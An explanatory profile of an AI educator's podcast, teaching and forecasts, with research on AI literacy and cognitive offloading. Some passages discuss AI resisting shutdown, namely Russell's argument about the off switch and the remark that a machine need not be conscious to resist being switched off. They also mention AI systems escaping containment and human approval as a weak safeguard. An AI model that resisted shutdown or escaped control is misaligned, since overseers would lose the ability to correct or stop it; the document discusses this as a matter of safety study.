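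Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data compiled for *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show about 357,000 rides a week in California that month. The cars drove nearly half their miles with no passenger, so the business may be less healthy than the number of rides suggests. Waymo is still expanding area by area, and in October it added nearly 250 square miles in five places (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

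Scott did not apply his own lesson from Deep Blue's chess victory to driving. A Waymo car can compete with a taxi driver in San Francisco even if it could not handle a farm track in Wales.

He also half expected the disappointment over self-driving cars to bring on an AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest like those of the 1970s and late 1980s. Everyone he had asked said it wouldn't, and they were right. ChatGPT came out within weeks of the interview, and investment soared. Scott was still thinking about a downturn in December 2025, when he and two guests discussed whether an AI bubble might burst in the coming year, according to the podcast's show notes. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported, but a fall in stock prices doesn't necessarily mean a pause in the technology.

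Scott was more careful about AGI, and quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's remark that it could take five years or 500. An AI that had learned the video game Breakout had to retrain from scratch if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels, and he thought the first sign of a road to AGI would be an end to this kind of fragility. Today's general-purpose models switch between writing, programming and mathematics without retraining, so by his test that first sign has appeared. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, Digg reported. Legg works for a company that is trying to build AGI, but he has given roughly the same date since about 2011.

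### Fear and evidence in 2026

Scott discussed jobs again on 2 February 2026 in "The Future of Work", episode 294 of his podcast. In the show notes he wrote that fear and doubt on the subject had reached "epidemic proportions", and promised "some relief" along with data and informed speculation. He asked what was coming in robotics, what would happen to creative staff in marketing, and who would make decisions about the future workplace. The notes do not include his answers.

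Scott had been less reassuring in an earlier talk. According to its description on SpeakerHub, AI was "predicted to automate half of all jobs in the next decade" and millions of jobs were "evaporating". The prediction probably goes back to a 2013 study in which Carl Benedikt Frey, later a guest on the podcast, and Michael Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. They estimated which jobs machines might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two, not how many people would be out of work. Ten years after the study, American unemployment was at its lowest in half a century.

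Susskind (2025) notes in a lecture that 30% of American workers think robots and computers are likely to replace their jobs in their lifetime. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. So Scott was right to offer most workers some reassurance for now. But these figures don't settle his 2017 question, because they describe people working with AI, not machines that do the whole job.

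Students have to guess at the answer anyway. Business Standard reported that undergraduate enrolment in American computing courses fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, and press coverage linked the drop to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. Some students who chose another subject were exploring in Scott's sense, because they acted before the change reached them. But a degree takes about four years, and predictions about AI can go out of date in that time. Four years earlier, Scott was telling businesses that AI could not cope with limited data.

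## Public education: the Next Wave Institute and the podcast

Scott is responding to the changes AI brings by teaching people about it. He told Portia Yip in *Bringing the World of AI to Everyone* (2025) that AI is transforming life as much as the industrial revolution did, but 10 to 50 times as fast, and that people must understand it to keep up.

He also sees public understanding as some protection against AI's dangers. In a talk advertised on eSpeakers, he compares AI to a blind date that technologists have arranged for the human race, with most people having no idea whether they will meet the partner of their dreams or a narcissist who leaves them with the bill. He makes larger claims for education, calling it "so pivotal to the future of the human race" and today's students "the generation that will save the world" in his show notes for Artificial Intelligence and You (2025).

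Scott does not explain in these places how a better-informed public would make AI safer, but people who know how AI fails can use it more carefully, and voters who understand a danger can press governments to deal with it. Some of today's students will build AI systems or write the rules for them. The blind date comparison is poor in one respect, because people can leave a date but may not be able to avoid AI.

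### Coaches first, then schools

Scott founded the Next Wave Institute to do this teaching, but there is very little public record of the institute. eSpeakers and Lopez Research each describe it in one sentence, in nearly the same words, as an international organisation that teaches people to understand and use AI during technological disruption. Neither mentions any staff, courses, fees or students, and the institute does not appear to have its own website, so it may be little more than a name under which Scott teaches.

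His programme for coaches is only slightly better documented. It trains them to help clients become "resilient to exponential disruption", according to Qwoted. Training coaches is an efficient way to reach people, since 50 coaches with 20 clients each would reach 1,000, but it can spread mistakes just as widely. The advertisement for Scott's talk on coaching cites a study as predicting the automation of nearly half of all jobs within 15 years, which is probably a misreading of Frey and Osborne's 2013 study. According to the advertisement, AI models also double in size every three months. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs, rather than the size of the models, was doubling every 3.4 months. A coach who repeated these figures would alarm clients with forecasts that the researchers never made.

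More recently, Scott has worked with schools, helping them change their governance, curricula and teaching methods, according to his speaker page for the Future of Education Technology Conference. Governance here presumably means rules on matters such as which student data a teacher may give to a chatbot and when using one counts as cheating. The page describes him as founder of the Centre for AI in Canadian Learning, which has even less of a public record than the Next Wave Institute. Neither the page nor Yip's profile mentions the institute, so the centre may have replaced it.

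Scott told Yip that he trains teachers and students together, using a framework based on standards from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO published separate standards for the two groups in 2024. The student standard has 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, its techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. In each area, students progress from understanding to applying to creating. The teacher standard has 15 competencies, some about using AI to teach. Scott interviewed Mutlu Cukurova of University College London, who co-wrote it, for Artificial Intelligence and You in January 2025.

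Joint training makes sense because students often know the tools better than their teachers, while teachers know what an assignment is meant to teach. Schools also seem to need the help. Elizabeth Dhuey, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Global News that teachers were busier trying to catch cheats than working out how to use AI in class.

Scott has also taught adults at the University of Victoria since at least early 2021. He told Yip that before ChatGPT, his learners thought AI could answer anything, including whether God exists, and he had to steer them towards requests like a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. Learners now arrive with some experience. One found that AI could generate knitting patterns, and another used it to build a website for a bowling club. Yip works in the university's marketing department, so her article is unlikely to mention learners who got nothing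 from the course.

The most important thing Scott teaches them is probably his account of how a chatbot works. He says it is "completing a pattern", not reasoning as people do, and that knowing this makes learners feel more competent. His account explains well why a chatbot can invent a book that sounds real, since a plausible title fits the pattern as well as a true one, but it is a bad guide to what AI can do. A learner who concluded from the course that AI could not solve long-standing mathematical problems would have been wrong within months. AI systems have since solved some that had gone unsolved for decades, a development Scott discussed with a guest in September 2026.

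### An episode every week

Scott's podcast is much better documented than his institute. Every episode is meant to address the three questions of his 2022 book, including what AI is and how people can thrive alongside it. In the first episode, he promised guests ranging from neuroscientists to science fiction authors. A week later he interviewed Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, about how the island used technology against Covid-19 and disinformation.

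The podcast's format has hardly changed. Scott usually interviews one guest, splits the conversation over two weeks, and adds recent AI news. He puts transcripts on his blog, Human Cusp, and ends each year with a panel that reviews the past 12 months and makes predictions. The median episode lasts 34 minutes, according to the directory Play Podcasts.

Episode 311 came out on 1 June 2026, and the podcast's Podbean page listed 327 episodes in late September. That is one for every week since June 2020, which is unusual for a show with one host.

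The 50 episodes from 262 to 311, which cover the year to June 2026, give a fair idea of Scott's interests. The table counts each episode once, under the main subject of its show notes on Play Podcasts, and treats each half of a two-part interview as an episode. The nine most recent episodes had no notes there, so they are classified by their guests' descriptions.

| Main subject | Episodes |
|---|---|
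| Mind and consciousness | 11 |
| Schools and universities | 9 |
| AI risk and safety | 7 |
| Work and the economy | 5 |
| Thinking skills | 4 |
| Ethics | 4 |
| Art and fiction | 4 |
| Democracy | 2 |
| Other | 4 |

Some of these choices are debatable. For instance, Dagan Shani has made films about both existential risk and the future of work, and his two episodes count here as risk. The nine education episodes come from only five interviews. Still, no reasonable recount would make AI risk the podcast's main subject, even though Scott first wrote about AI as something that could destroy the human race.

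### What the guests argue

The guests who worry most about risk disagree about what to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that engineers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want. A machine that is sure its plan is good has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. An uncertain machine would treat someone reaching for the off switch as evidence that its plan is bad, and would allow it. Roman Yampolskiy, another guest, doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group Pause AI US, wants a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

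Elmore's proposed ban depends most on public education because it needs politicians who expect voters to care, whereas Russell's machines would work whether or not voters understood them. Scott's notes to the Elmore interview, from early 2026, include the question of what would change public opinion on AI safety, but do not record whether he agrees with a ban.

Scott has been blunter about the lack of public alarm. In a special episode on the history of existential risk in August 2026, he discussed cases of AI systems escaping containment "and the reactions - or lack thereof". He called the whole affair a "slow-motion train wreck". In September, he interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, about what it means to lose control of AI. In his notes on Podbean, he cited as one example an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company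 that hosts AI models.

Scott devotes more of the podcast to consciousness than to risk. His reason is that people constantly ask whether AI is conscious, and nobody can answer that for machines without first answering it for humans. His guests give incompatible answers. The neuroscientist Christof Koch is a leading supporter of integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole. The theory's measure of this is φ (phi). A camera sensor has almost none, because each pixel would record the same light even if the sensor were cut into pieces. On this theory, ordinary computers also have very little φ, whatever program they run, so a chatbot would not be conscious even if it behaved exactly like a person.

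Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who was on the podcast in August and September 2026, is much more open to the idea that the right program could make a computer conscious. Suzanne Gildert, a physicist who appeared in December 2025, is trying to build conscious AI with quantum computers, according to the notes of Artificial Intelligence and You (2025). No experiment has settled whether a computer can be conscious, and in 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

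These questions are morally serious if machines can suffer, but they matter much less for controlling AI, because a machine does not need to be conscious to resist being switched off. Listeners could hear all 11 episodes on the mind and learn little about whether humans can keep AI under control.

Carl Benedikt Frey's two episodes, from September 2025, are closer to that question, although their subject is economics. Frey argues that progress depends on how technology and institutions fit together, and worries about growing centralisation in China and declining dynamism in the United States. His argument suggests that the prospects of the individuals Scott coaches to adapt depend heavily on decisions they have little influence over.

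### Whether AI weakens thinking

Michael Gerlich, of SBS Swiss Business School, appeared in four of the 50 episodes, more than any other guest. Scott invited him to discuss *AI Tools in Society* (2025), a study of what Gerlich calls cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. The correlation was -0.68, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. Younger people used AI more and scored lower.

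That is a strong correlation, but it cannot show that AI caused the low scores. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, or younger people may differ from older ones for reasons unrelated to AI. The survey also relied heavily on self-reported habits. Scott wrote in his notes that the result "demands we pay attention", which is fair as long as nobody treats it as proof.

An experiment in Turkish high schools gives better evidence of causation. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice, gave others a version that offered hints instead of answers, and left a third group with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%. When the researchers took it away for an exam, its users scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The version with hints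 raised practice scores even more and did almost no harm to exam scores.

So it matters how a school uses AI, which supports Scott's decision to work on teaching methods. It also suggests an answer to his question to Gerlich about why AI should be different from calculators, which many people wrongly expected to ruin students' maths. A calculator leaves the student to decide which sum to do, but a chatbot can make that decision as well as do the arithmetic.

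Several of Scott's guests on education also talked about cheating. Alyson King, a political scientist at Ontario Tech University, discussed software that tries to detect AI-written work, and in his notes Scott mentions students it wrongly flagged. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of honest essays would flag 500 a year at a university that receives 50,000 honest essays. AI literacy helps here because teachers who understand this are less likely to treat a flag as proof.

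### Does AI literacy change what people do?

AI literacy usually means more than knowing how AI works. A definition quoted by Brock University, in Ontario, also includes using AI ethically and communicating and collaborating with it. Research on whether teaching produces these abilities is at an early stage, and some of it is discouraging.

Puppart and Aru tested a very simple kind of teaching in *Short-Term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations* (2025). They gave some high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They accepted the wrong suggestions 52% of the time. The text did not significantly change that rate, but students who read it rejected more of the correct suggestions.

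Scott's learners get several sessions and time to experiment, which is much more than a single text. But knowing more about AI can make people overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with ChatGPT's help. Most overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. This should worry Scott a little, given how much he values making people feel competent.

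His method may also put some people off. Tully, Longoni and Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who know less about AI are generally keener to use it, largely because it seems magical to them. An explanation based on patterns removes the magic. That could reduce risk by making people more careful, but it could also make them less eager to adopt AI, and Scott's courses are supposed to encourage adoption too.

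These results matter for control because many safety plans rely on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an AI's decisions. If people accept half of the wrong answers to a maths puzzle, their approval is a weak safeguard when the stakes are higher and the machine is faster. Scott and Chiodo discussed the problems with human approval in their interview.

### Whether informed citizens make AI safer

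Scott's argument about politics is better supported. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Educators can therefore talk about both. However, worry reported in a survey may not last or lead to political pressure.

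Public knowledge has helped control a dangerous technology before. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in aerosol sprays could destroy the ozone layer, and many Americans stopped buying the sprays before their government banned most of them in 1978. In 1987 countries agreed to phase out the gases worldwide, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

But manufacturers already knew how to make a spray can without the gases. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence that reliably does what people want. Voters cannot force companies to discover how by a certain date, but they can demand that companies test their systems, report accidents or stop building more powerful ones. This could give researchers more time for the technical work, which is the best argument for Scott's approach. The approach requires him to teach people what to ask of companies and governments, as well as how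 to use a chatbot for tasks such as planning a wedding.

It also requires a large audience. The podcast had been downloaded 396,300 times by late September 2026, or about 1,200 times per episode, including years of downloads for the older ones. In 2022, Lopez Research put its audience at more than 1,000 listeners. Those are good numbers for an independent podcast, but far too small to move public opinion directly. Amii, one of Canada's three national AI institutes, works on a much larger scale. It reports training more than 6,600 teachers and reaching 1.3 million learners, though "reaching" someone may mean as little as one lesson.

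A small audience can still matter if it includes teachers. If 50 teachers learned something from Scott and each taught it to 100 students a year, he would indirectly reach 5,000 students a year, about four times the average episode's downloads. But this route is slow, since a student who turned 15 in 2026 cannot vote until 2029, two years after the earliest date Scott gave for machines that can do knowledge work as well as people.
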